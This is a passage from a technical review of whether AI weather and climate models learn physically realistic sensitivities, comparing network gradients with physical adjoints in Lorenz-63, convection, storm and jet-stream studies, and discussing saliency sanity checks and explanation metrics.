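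Other work on the same system supports the central part of this interpretation, that low forecast error is weak evidence that a model has learned the right sensitivities. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks to reproduce Lorenz-63, including one with an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points. They calculated that network's Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small differences grow or shrink. The growth rate was close to the true value of about 0.9, but the rate of shrinking, which should have been about −14.5, was wrong.

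The probable reason is a lack of data. A difference that shrinks at a rate of 14.5 falls to less than 3% of its size within 0.25 time units, so a long simulation contains hardly any pairs of states that differ in that direction. The same problem arose with the two neighbouring grid points whose temperatures almost never differed. In the corridor, the direction of growth dominates the Jacobian, and the training data contain many examples of it. On the lobes, poorly sampled directions carry more weight in the comparison. The network may therefore have learned the growing direction well everywhere, without having learned the corridor's dynamics better overall.

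Wang, Chen and Thuerey (2026) report results consistent with this account in *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity*. They trained networks on data from several systems, including fluid flows, and used the networks' Jacobians to find the disturbances that grow fastest. The method identified the dominant instabilities without using the governing equations. An emulator's gradient can therefore provide information about growing disturbances even if it is unreliable about others.

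Noise in the training data can remove even this advantage. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, trained networks on Lorenz-63 data with added noise equal to 10% of the data's standard deviation. With ordinary training, the network's estimates of how fast each variable was changing were moderately accurate over most of the attractor, but its Jacobians were completely wrong. The rate estimates were worst near where trajectories switch lobes. Higgs and colleagues trained their network on 128,000 noise-free states, so its good agreement in the corridor may not carry over to networks trained on real observations.

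### Four networks and one convecting fluid

A system with three variables has no spatial dimension, so it cannot be used to test whether a network finds the right locations. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, by Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), uses Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the motion of a fluid between a warm lower plate and a cold upper one. Warm fluid rises in plumes and cold fluid sinks, forming circulating cells. The two-dimensional simulation represents temperature and velocity on a grid of 128 × 64 points.

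The team trained four networks on the same 50 simulations, with the same loss function and optimiser. FNO and AFNO represent the fields as sums of waves. Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB use attention, in which the network learns how much each location should draw on others. Swin applies attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer, and IFactFormer-RB applies it along one axis of the grid at a time. Each network predicts the next state, then uses that prediction as input for the following step.

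On 20 other simulations, every network's average error stayed below about 12% of the size of the fields for 100 steps. IFactFormer-RB was the most accurate, at under 6%, followed by Swin, AFNO and FNO. For the Nusselt number, which measures how much heat the convection carries from one plate to the other, Swin's error grew steadily and eventually exceeded AFNO's.

Chen and colleagues compared sensitivities using the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead. They computed the gradient of this average with respect to the temperature and velocity fields at earlier times, once through each network and once with an adjoint of the simulation. This is a matched adjoint because it comes from the same equations that generated the training data and gives the gradient of the same quantity.

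In the physical reference, the sensitivity to early temperatures forms a long band some distance from the target. The band lies along the edge of a convective structure that later moves into the target region, so it shows where the relevant fluid comes from. IFactFormer-RB reproduced the band and its movement towards the target. Swin produced scattered patches of positive and negative sensitivity, which were too strong near the target and almost absent along much of the true path.

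| Network | Rank in forecast accuracy | Mean relative error of sensitivities | Mean cosine similarity to the adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |

The relative error is the size of the difference between the two sensitivity fields divided by the size of the adjoint's field. A map with zero sensitivity everywhere would have a relative error of 1, so three of the four networks did worse than a blank map by this measure. Part of the error comes from exaggerated amplitudes, which a researcher could correct by rescaling. But a field with a cosine similarity of 0.3 would still have a relative error of about 0.95 after the best rescaling, because most of its pattern is wrong.

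Swin was second in forecast accuracy, and almost as accurate as IFactFormer-RB over those 20 steps, but its sensitivities were no closer to the adjoint than those of FNO, the least accurate network. The networks differed in the same way with other target regions and longer lead times. Forecast accuracy was somewhat informative, since the most accurate network also had the best sensitivities, but four networks are too few to estimate how closely the two are usually related.

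### Faithful gradients of physically wrong networks

A network with an erratic gradient could match the adjoint poorly and still respond correctly to changes of realistic size, because gradients describe only infinitesimal changes. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding perturbations of various sizes to the initial state and running both the simulation and the networks from the altered states.

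They first compared the adjoint's predictions with the simulation's actual responses. The differences were small for all but the largest perturbations, so a linear approximation was adequate for most of the experiment. Each network's gradient also closely predicted that network's response. But the networks' responses differed from the simulation's by much more than the error in the linear approximation could explain. IFactFormer-RB came closest to the simulation, followed by AFNO, FNO and Swin, and this order was the same for every size of perturbation.

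This experiment distinguishes faithfulness from physical realism more clearly than a comparison of heatmaps can. The gradients faithfully described what the networks would do, but the networks were physically wrong because the fluid would have done something else.

Meteorologists estimate a forecast's uncertainty by running a model from many slightly different initial states and measuring how far the results spread. A network with the wrong sensitivities will produce the wrong spread, even if its forecast from the best estimate of the initial state is accurate.

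Chen and colleagues suggest that the wave-based networks lose localised pathways when they discard fine detail, and that Swin's shifting windows break up its sensitivities. They offer these as hypotheses because the networks may also differ in size, in how training progressed and in the smoothness of their building blocks. They report the spread of scores across 20 test simulations, which does not show how much a score would change if the same architecture were retrained from a different random start. The comparison is therefore better evidence that networks with similar forecasts can have different sensitivities than that one architecture is better than another.

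### Training a network to have the right slopes

If predictions alone do not determine the sensitivities, training can include the sensitivities too. Park and colleagues added the difference between the network's Jacobian and the true Jacobian to the training loss. For one type of network, this reduced the combined error in the three Lyapunov exponents from about 9.7 to 0.01, although the accuracy of the predicted rates of change was similar. The network was therefore large enough to represent the system, so its size did not cause the original error.

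A network's Jacobian can match the true system's at the training states and still be wrong between them. Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026) therefore compare the two Jacobians at randomly shifted states in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*. For small shifts, this also penalises errors in how the Jacobian changes from state to state. They tested the method on a system of 396 variables with slow, large-scale waves and fast, small-scale motions. When they increased the external forcing, networks trained only on unshifted Jacobians drifted into unrealistically large oscillations, while those trained with the new method kept realistic statistics. This matters for climate projections, where forcing also moves beyond the range in the training data.

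Both methods need a physical model that can supply the true derivatives. They are therefore useful for building a fast substitute for a slow simulation, but not for discovering a mechanism that nobody has yet written as equations. Ko and colleagues avoid the need for a physical model by using groups of neighbouring states in the data. During training, they compare how each group spreads or contracts in the data and in the network, leaving out the closest neighbours because noise hides their true separation. This greatly improved the network's Jacobians, even with noisy data. The method can help only where the data contain suitable neighbours, and close matches become rarer as the number of variables grows. The largest system they tested had six variables.

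### What changes in a realistic system

Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case. It has three variables, all of which the network receives exactly, and its equations are completely known. The convection benchmark has far more values, but it is a two-dimensional fluid with fixed temperatures at the plates and no clouds, rotation or land. A network's failure in such favourable conditions is good reason to doubt the link between skill and physical realism elsewhere. Success is less informative, because real forecasts involve processes and gaps in the data that these systems leave out. Chen and colleagues also study El Niño forecasts, where they had no adjoint and so relied on less direct evidence.

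Adjoint sensitivities are also local and first-order. Errico warns that they become useless once a perturbation is, or grows, too large for the linear approximation to hold. A sensitivity computed for today's atmosphere may correctly describe the effect of a tenth of a degree over a day but be badly wrong about several degrees over a season. An attribution relative to a distant baseline covers a larger change, but the path used to compute its physical reference can pass through off-manifold states. A full simulation of the altered state gives more direct evidence than either method of what would happen if a large part of the ocean were much cooler.

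Even a correct sensitivity leaves part of the mechanism unexplained. Errico notes that sensitivity fields do not directly show why a change has its effect, and that those for his cyclone were hard to interpret because several processes acted at once. In the convection benchmark, the adjoint shows that a change within the band of sensitivity would alter the outcome at the target, and researchers can see why by watching the simulated warm fluid travel from the band to the target.

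With a real weather model, the reference becomes uncertain. The physical model and the network may differ in their variables, resolution, starting conditions and the quantity whose sensitivity researchers calculate. Chen and colleagues point out that any of these differences could produce a mismatch that looks like an error in the network's gradient. They could rule out such differences only because the same simulation had supplied both the training data and the adjoint.

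## Comparing AI weather models with the adjoints of physical models

Researchers testing an AI weather model have no matched adjoint like the one Chen and colleagues had for their convecting fluid, so they use the adjoint of an existing physical model for comparison. Two such comparisons reached very different conclusions.

### A storm in the Bay of Biscay

Cyclone Xynthia formed south of the Azores in February 2010, moved over Portugal, northern Spain and western France, and killed more than 50 people. In 2014, Doyle and colleagues used the adjoint of COAMPS, a US Navy weather model, to identify which features of the atmosphere had made the storm so strong. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the calculation with an AI model, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), and compared the resulting maps with those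 from COAMPS.

The quantity they explained was the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay, 36 hours after the start of the forecast:

K = (1/N) · Σᵢ ½(uᵢ² + vᵢ²),

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the eastward and northward winds at each of N grid points. SFNO predicts six hours at a time, so the team ran it six times in a row and then carried the gradient of K back through all six runs to the initial state. This takes minutes on a single processor.

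In both models, the largest sensitivities to moisture followed a filament of air about 40 km wide, stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. It lay inside an atmospheric river about 700 km wide and 6,500 km long. Adding moisture to the filament and removing it from the air alongside would have strengthened the wind, so the wind depended on the contrast in moisture between the two as well as the amount. In both models, the sensitivities to temperature also followed the river, and the sensitivities to the north–south wind formed an S-shaped pattern off Portugal.

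However, SFNO's patterns were smoother than those of COAMPS, even though its grid is finer (about 28 km, against 45 km for the COAMPS maps). Baño-Medina and colleagues think this is because AI models resolve less detail than their grids suggest. SFNO's peak values were generally lower, but small sensitivities in irrelevant places made the total over the map similar. SFNO also had a positive sensitivity high in the atmosphere, for which the team knew of no physical reason.

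SFNO depended most on geopotential, which describes the height of surfaces of equal pressure. COAMPS derives geopotential from other variables. Since the height of a pressure surface depends strongly on the temperature and humidity of the air below it, some of the influence that SFNO's gradient assigns to geopotential would probably appear under temperature or moisture in COAMPS.

To test the gradient, the team changed SFNO's initial state by up to about 1 K and 1 m/s, the size of ordinary errors in initial states. The kinetic energy rose by as much as 70 m²/s² in places, compared with forecast values of just over 200 m²/s². Changes of the opposite sign lowered it by a similar amount, and the original changes had almost no effect on it when moved 20 degrees west. COAMPS had responded similarly, though with a larger change in surface pressure.

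The main weakness of the study is that the team judged the similarity between the maps by eye. They give no score for the agreement, and the colour scales differ from map to map, which makes differences in strength hard to see. The study also covers only one storm, which was in SFNO's training data, though it made up only 0.01% of the samples.

In a conference talk, *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) reported correlations of 0.7 or more between AI and physical sensitivities in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. Xynthia is therefore unlikely to have been an unusually favourable case, but a correlation of 0.7 means that one map accounts for only about half the variance of the other. Doyle also led the 2014 study and took part in the 2025 one, so the three results come from overlapping teams.

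### One point in the jet stream

In *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion about two other AI models. Data assimilation combines new observations with a recent forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. 4D-Var, one of its most advanced forms, uses an adjoint to work out how the initial state should change to fit the observations. If the adjoint is wrong, an observation in one place will lead to unrealistic changes elsewhere.

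Tian and colleagues compared two AI models with a physical model, MPAS-A. The first AI model was GraphCast, from Google DeepMind. The second was NeuralGCM, which solves the equations of motion with conventional code and uses neural networks only for processes such as clouds and radiation. The researchers picked a point in the core of a jet stream on 1 January 2022 and calculated how the temperature there depended on the state of the atmosphere six hours earlier. A strong jet can carry air about 1,000 km in that time, so most of the sensitivity should lie upstream.

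| Sensitivity to | MPAS-A | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Wave pattern upstream | Nothing upstream; strong signal at the point itself |
| Eastward wind | Smooth pattern upstream | Similar pattern and strength, but noisier; strong signal at the point itself |
| Humidity | Pattern upstream | Similar distance upstream, but about ten times as strong; strong signal at the point itself |

A forward calculation gave a similar result. When the team changed the wind at the point, GraphCast had a strong response there six hours later, while MPAS-A had none. NeuralGCM did better, with recognisable sensitivity upstream, but it had noise at various heights, especially in temperature. Tian and colleagues think the noise comes from its neural networks, since conventional code handles the large-scale flow. Their 2026 journal article on the same subject refers to "fundamental limitations" in its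 title.

A programming error is unlikely to explain the signal at the starting point, because GraphCast's forward and backward calculations agreed to 15 digits. The signal may instead arise because GraphCast makes a forecast by adding a learned change to the current state. A disturbance therefore stays where it is unless the learned change cancels it. Real weather states seldom differ from one another at only one grid point, so the training data contained few examples from which the network could learn that cancellation.

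### Why the two results differ

SFNO being a better network than GraphCast can't be the only explanation, because GraphCast agrees with COAMPS in the example Doyle and Lloveras give, a 48-hour forecast of heavy rain in California.

The choice of target probably matters more. Baño-Medina and colleagues averaged their target over about 500 grid points, while Tian and colleagues used a single point. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so noise that varies from point to point partly cancels. If the noise were independent at every point, averaging over 500 points would reduce it by a factor of about 22.

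The lead times also differed. Growing disturbances dominate the sensitivities of longer forecasts, and the experiments with the Lorenz equations suggest that networks learn those disturbances best. Over 36 hours, a developing storm amplifies the physically important part of the pattern, whereas a spurious signal has little time to fade in six hours, which is a single step for GraphCast.

The COAMPS adjoint includes clouds, rain and convection, but the MPAS-A adjoint includes only the large-scale motion of the air, so it omits the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses. GraphCast's stronger sensitivity to humidity could therefore be partly correct. However, most of the excess was above the 250 hPa level, roughly 10 km up, where the air is too dry for condensation to release much heat. Units may better explain the excess there, because humidity varies so little at that height that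 a weak dependence on it, relative to its normal variation, becomes a large sensitivity per gram of water.

| Study | AI model | Quantity explained | Lead time | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baño-Medina and colleagues | SFNO | Average kinetic energy over a bay | 36 hours | COAMPS adjoint, with clouds and rain |
| Tian and colleagues | GraphCast, NeuralGCM | Temperature at one point | 6 hours | MPAS-A adjoint, large-scale flow only |
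| Doyle and Lloveras | GraphCast in the example shown | Precipitation in the example shown | About 48 hours | COAMPS adjoint |

A fair test would compare several AI models with more than one physical adjoint, using the same event, target and lead time throughout. Without such a test, we cannot tell from these studies which AI model has the most realistic sensitivities.

### The limits of a physical reference

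Even a complete adjoint is an approximation, partly because some processes in the atmosphere switch on and off. Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, note that people who write adjoints have to choose how to treat such processes. Suppose that a model produces rain whenever humidity q exceeds 10 grams per kilogram:

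rain = max(0, q − 10).

At q = 9.9 the derivative is 0, so an exact adjoint implies that extra moisture has no effect, but adding 0.5 produces 0.4 units of rain. At q = 10.1 the derivative is 1, which implies that removing 0.5 would reduce the rain by 0.5. The actual reduction is only 0.1, because that was all the rain there was. A network that had learned a smoother function, with a slope of 0.5 near the threshold, would differ from the adjoint at both points, but its predictions for these changes would be off by 0.15, compared with 0.4 for the adjoint.

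The network's gradient is just as local as an adjoint sensitivity, so Baño-Medina and colleagues are right only in a limited sense when they describe it as free from the assumption that disturbances grow linearly. Its real advantages are that software computes it automatically and fast enough for researchers to recalculate it after every small change to the initial state.

Doyle and Lloveras consider GraphCast's gradients valid for ten days or more, which is longer than physical adjoints remain valid. For Storm Pedro, which hit western Europe in February 2026, they calculated sensitivities five days ahead. The patterns tilted upstream with height, as they do in adjoint calculations for shorter periods. The similarity is encouraging, but at ten days there is no physical adjoint to compare the gradients with.

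When an AI model and a physical model disagree, the AI model isn't necessarily the one that is wrong, because physical models make forecasting errors too. For Xynthia's kinetic energy over the bay, SFNO had a typical error of 58 m²/s², compared with 82 m²/s² for the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The comparison somewhat favours SFNO, because the team measured both errors against ERA5, the dataset that supplied SFNO's initial state.

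Agreement is not conclusive either. Baño-Medina and colleagues argue that a result is more credible when two such different methods produce it, but the methods are not fully independent. SFNO was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces by combining observations with short forecasts from a physical model. Some of SFNO's physical realism may therefore come from equations much like those in COAMPS.

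### Learning from observations alone

GraphDOP, an experimental AI model at ECMWF, avoids this overlap because it learns directly from observations, such as satellite measurements of radiation and readings from weather stations. In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) examined how the model's sensitivities developed during training. In one example, they calculated how a 12-hour forecast of air temperature on Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean, depended on satellite readings from a microwave channel that responds to temperature about 3 km above the surface.

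After 1,500 training steps, the sensitivities were small. After 50,000, they formed a clear pattern, with the largest values west of the island, where the prevailing wind comes from. GraphDOP's design limits how far information can travel in each layer of the network, which helps keep the sensitivities near the island. But the network probably had to learn from the data that the west matters more than the east.

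The second example is a storm that began as Hurricane Martin and reached Ireland on 8 November 2022. For a 24-hour forecast of surface pressure in Ireland, the most influential humidity readings were slightly to the west, where the storm was at the time. For 48-hour and 72-hour forecasts, the most influential readings were farther west, around the low-pressure systems of those days. Laloyaux and colleagues compare this to how a physical model moves air masses, but concede that their interpretation is arguably speculative.

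They did not calculate a physical adjoint for either case, and the comparison would not be straightforward because a satellite reading does not cause the weather. The forecast's sensitivity to a reading combines what the reading indicates about the air with what the air does next, and it also depends on which other observations the model has. The closest physical counterpart is an adjoint calculation that carries sensitivities back through both the forecast and the data assimilation system.

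Weather centres have used a related tool since the early 2000s to estimate how much each observation improved a forecast. Let e(x) be the forecast error when the initial state is x, let x_b be the estimated state before the new observations, and let x_a be the estimate that includes them. Then

e(x_a) − e(x_b) ≈ (x_a − x_b) · ½[∇e(x_b) + ∇e(x_a)],

where ∇e is the gradient of the error with respect to the initial state. This is Integrated Gradients with x_b as the baseline, except that it averages the gradient over only the two ends of the line. Two points are enough if the slope changes at a constant rate. The assimilation system then divides the result among the observations. When Laloyaux and colleagues adapted the tool to GraphDOP, they found that the model combines information from satellites and conventional instruments. That shows which data the forecasts use, but says little about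 whether GraphDOP moves the air correctly.

### Correcting the start of a forecast

A gradient also shows how to change the initial state so that a forecast improves. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, ran GraphCast from 732 start times in 2020, measured the error L of each forecast against ERA5, and repeatedly adjusted the initial state x:

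x_new = x − η · ∂L/∂x,

where η controls the size of the step. They began with the first two days of each forecast and gradually extended the period to 14 days. On average, the adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86%, and in no case by less than 77%. In 61 cases, the pair extended the period to 32 days, and the forecasts then had statistically significant skill for 33 days. The traditional limit for forecasts of this kind is about two weeks.

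Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather that followed. Every estimate of the initial state, called an analysis, contains errors, and the adjustments may improve the forecast by correcting them. But they may also compensate for errors that the model makes later.

For example, suppose the temperature anomaly in some region is 10 and the atmosphere multiplies it by 1.1 over the next day, to give 11. A model that leaves the anomaly unchanged will forecast 10. Raising the initial value to 11 makes the forecast perfect, even though the original value was correct and the model was wrong. A second model with the right multiplier would reveal the mistake, because it would forecast 12.1 from the altered value. If the second model had the same fault as the first, it would also forecast 11, and the adjustment would appear correct.

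Some evidence suggests that the adjustments correct errors in the analysis. They were about as large as typical analysis errors. Their average over all 732 cases strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other research suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. However, adding the average adjustment to every initial state reduced the forecast error by only 1–2% over 30 days. Nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each start time, which are much harder to interpret.

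Vonich and Hakim also used the adjusted states to start Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. At four days, the error fell by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Some of the difference has technical causes. For instance, Pangu-Weather receives only half of the adjusted information because it takes one state as input, while GraphCast takes two successive states. Even so, the result suggests that many of the adjustments suited GraphCast in particular. Vonich and Hakim's 2024 heatwave study had found comparable improvements in the two models, which they took as a sign that model error was not important, but they revised that conclusion after studying the larger sample.

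The method may also resemble an adversarial attack, a tiny change to an input that misleads a network. Vonich and Hakim think this is unlikely, partly because attackers try to increase a network's error and the method reduces it. That distinction is weak because many attacks reduce the distance to an output the attacker has chosen, and here that output is ERA5. In 12 cases, the method worked equally well with MERRA-2, a different reconstruction of past weather. This shows that the improvement does not depend on ERA5, but a method that fitted whatever target it received would also work equally well with both.

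### Separating errors in the state from errors in the model

Vonich and Hakim (November 2026) tested the alternative directly in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* by changing GraphCast and keeping the initial state fixed. For each of 36 start times in 2017, they adjusted the network's weights to fit the following ten days. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two much smaller tables to each large table of weights, so relatively few numbers need adjusting.

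Adjusting only the initial state reduced the error over the ten days by 79%, adjusting only the weights reduced it by 76%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. The improvement in GraphCast's forecasts of pressure patterns stayed between 74% and 80% as the balance between the two kinds of adjustment was varied from almost entirely weights to almost entirely initial state. A close fit to the weather that followed therefore cannot show whether the analysis or the model was wrong.

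The next experiment used Pangu-Weather as a check, keeping a change to the initial state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If the change improved only GraphCast's forecast, the procedure changed GraphCast's weights instead. The table gives the average reduction, over ten days, in the error of the 500 hPa height, a standard measure of pressure patterns about 5.5 km up.

| Forecast | Without the check | With the check |
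|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, adjusted initial state only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, same initial state | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, adjusted initial state and weights | – | 75% |

With the check, the initial state accounted for less than half as much of GraphCast's improvement as without it, and changes to the weights accounted for most of the difference. This suggests that much of the original adjustment had compensated for GraphCast's own errors or fitted one stretch of weather.

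The remaining 31% does not necessarily come from correcting the analysis. Pangu-Weather's 21% is not an independent result, because the procedure selected changes that improved this score. A third model not used in the selection would provide a better test. The two models may also share errors, including any from ERA5, and Vonich and Hakim say that only independent observations could show that the new initial states are more accurate. The changes to the weights also do not cleanly represent GraphCast's faults, because they made the day-five forecast 9% worse when used without the matching initial state.

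Vonich and Hakim now also doubt their earlier view that the 30-day forecasts are evidence about the atmosphere's predictability. When they let the weights change every day, the error fell by 87%, but they could not tell meaningful correction from overfitting.

Physical models have the same problem. In 2005, Isaksen and colleagues examined adjoint calculations of the changes to the initial conditions that would most have improved a 48-hour forecast. Measuring the error in different ways led to markedly different changes with similar benefits, and the changes often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse. A perfectly faithful gradient would not remove this ambiguity, because it shows which changes would reduce the forecast error but not which ones correct real errors in the initial conditions.

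A physical model would be a more independent check than a second AI model, and Vonich and Hakim suggest testing their initial states in one. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather* (2026) describes a similar test for a different purpose. The researchers used the AI model FuXi to find the initial disturbances that would grow most in twelve tropical cyclones, then introduced the same disturbances into WRF, a physical model. The disturbances grew in much the same way in both models. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two maps, because WRF calculated the growth from its own equations. But the test covered only disturbances that grow quickly, and FuXi could still be wrong about those that should fade, like the one that stayed in place in GraphCast's jet stream.

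## Sanity checks and metrics that need no ground truth

Most networks in Earth science have no physical counterpart with an adjoint, and for a real forecast nobody knows the correct contributions of the inputs. Researchers can still run tests that need only the network and the explanation method. The simplest is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. If a heatmap looks the same afterward, it cannot have been showing what the network learned.

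### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back to the input. After each step, they explained the same image again and compared the new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. This network classified more than 95% of the training images correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

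The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. So did GradCAM, which highlights the regions to which a network's last convolutional layer responds. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers the team scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues compare this method to an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions without using a trained network. The outline of a bird is easy to mistake for a good explanation of the label "bird".

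Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient maps still showed the shape of the bird after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But when pixels were ranked by signed attribution, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

For example, suppose two grid points in an El Niño month have temperature anomalies of 3 and 0.1, and the trained network's gradient is (0.5, −0.4). Input×Gradient gives (1.5, −0.04). With a random gradient of (−0.6, 0.7), it gives (−1.8, 0.07). Both signs change, but the first point has a much larger absolute value in both maps because the same large anomaly multiplies both gradients. A map of absolute values for such a month could therefore show a bright tropical Pacific even if the network had learned nothing. The Seattle heatmap is less prone to this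 problem because the last step in producing it did not use the temperature at each grid point.

### What passing and failing mean

A method that ignores the weights cannot show what a particular network has learned, so a clear failure is a good reason to reject it for that purpose. Passing is much weaker evidence that the method's explanations are correct. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. For example, a gradient map with every sign reversed would pass as easily as the correct one.

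A map of pure noise would also pass the randomization test, as long as the method drew new noise each time, because the maps before and after scrambling the network's weights would be unrelated. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this for the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two images are. The test therefore favours noisy methods over clean ones. Since the gradients of deep networks resemble noise, some of the gradient's good performance on the test may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

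Binder and colleagues also object that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers of a climate network do not respond to temperatures over the Sahara, random layers above them cannot restore that information, so a faithful map should show nothing there before or after the scrambling. The two maps therefore have to resemble each other to some extent, and only a less faithful method could make them completely different. The problem is worse in networks with skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the outputs remained correlated with the originals after the team scrambled a layer.

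In a different test, the team then replaced parts of each image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the influential regions better than the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients did. The two tests can disagree because a good classifier usually relies on the object in the picture, so a method that outlines the object will do well in the blurring test even if it takes little account of the weights. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

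The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these tests.

The result also depends on which layer is scrambled. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method for explaining why a network represents two items as similar or different. Scrambling any one of the first three layers left a correlation of about 0.1 between the old and new maps, while scrambling only the fourth left a correlation of 0.92. The average over the four layers, 0.31, is therefore not representative of any single layer.

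*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two modified versions of the test. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when the weights are random, instead of comparing two maps.

### Predicting the decade from a temperature map

Bommer and colleagues applied a wider set of tests to a climate problem. They used a task from Labe and Barnes, who in 2021 trained a network to identify the decade of a global map of annual-mean air temperature. The maps come from 40 simulations with one climate model, CESM1. The simulations share a warming trend because they have the same greenhouse gases and other external influences, but their natural variability differs because each starts from slightly different atmospheric conditions. Each simulation runs from 1920 to 2080, which gives 6,440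 maps of 13,680 grid points each.

The network assigns a probability to each of 20 decades. To estimate the year, the researchers multiply each probability by the central year of its decade and add up the results. If the network gives the 1920s a probability of 0.6 and the 1930s 0.4, the estimate is 0.6 × 1925 + 0.4 × 1935 = 1929.

The team trained a dense network and a small convolutional network on maps from 32 simulations and tested them on maps from the other eight. The dense network identified the correct decade for 67% of the test maps and the convolutional network for 71%. Their typical errors in predicting the year were 5.1 and 4.5 years, respectively.

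Different methods gave noticeably different explanations of the same prediction. For a map of 2068, Deep SHAP and the z rule of LRP agreed over Australia and much of the Antarctic, but they gave contributions of opposite sign in some other areas.

The team compared nine methods on the dense network and added LRP's composite rule for the convolutional one. The gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad measure sensitivity, while the other methods estimate contributions. NoiseGrad averages the gradient over copies of the network with slightly altered weights, and FusionGrad alters both the weights and the input.

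### Five properties and how to calculate them

Bommer and colleagues scored every method on five properties, using two metrics per property. In the formulas below, Φ(x) is the explanation of input x, and ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in v.

Robustness means that a small change in the input leads to only a small change in the explanation. To calculate the local Lipschitz estimate, the researcher adds weak random noise δ to the temperature map several times and takes the largest value of

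‖Φ(x) − Φ(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖.

If noise of length 0.1 changes the explanation by 0.5, the ratio is 5. A lower score is better.

A faithfulness test checks whether changing the grid points with the highest attributions changes the prediction. In a test called ROAD (Remove and Debias), the researcher replaces the values at the top 1% of grid points with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus a little noise. They repeat this for the top 2%, 3% and so on up to 50%, each time recording the proportion of maps for which the predicted decade stays the same. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A lower score is better, because it means that predictions change after fewer grid points are replaced.

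Complexity metrics measure how concentrated an explanation is. One of them, sparseness, is the Gini index that economists use for inequality of income. With the sizes of the d attributions sorted from the smallest, a₁, to the largest, it equals

Σᵢ (2i − d − 1) · aᵢ / (d · Σᵢ aᵢ).

For four grid points, attributions of (1, 1, 1, 1) have a sparseness of 0, and attributions of (0, 0, 0, 1) have a sparseness of 0.75. The team considers higher sparseness better because a map with a few prominent features is easier to interpret.

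Localisation measures how well the explanation agrees with a region chosen in advance. The Top-K metric is the proportion of the highest-ranked grid points, here the top 10%, that lie inside the region. Bommer and colleagues chose a box over the North Atlantic, where the simulations contain a patch of cooling that Labe and Barnes had found to be relevant to the network's decisions.

The last property, randomisation, is based on a test by Adebayo and colleagues. The score is the average correlation between the original explanation and explanations produced after the network's layers are perturbed. Lower is better, because an explanation should change when the network does. A second metric keeps the network unchanged and compares the explanation of the predicted decade with that of another decade chosen at random.

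### Putting the metrics on one scale

Raw scores are hard to compare, because some are best at 0 and others at 1, and the Lipschitz estimate has no upper limit. Bommer and colleagues therefore borrowed the skill score from weather forecasting, where it measures the improvement over a simple reference forecast. Their reference is a map of random numbers between 0 and 1. If q is a method's raw score and r the random map's, the skill is

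1 − q/r, if a perfect score is 0;

(q − r)/(1 − r), if a perfect score is 1.

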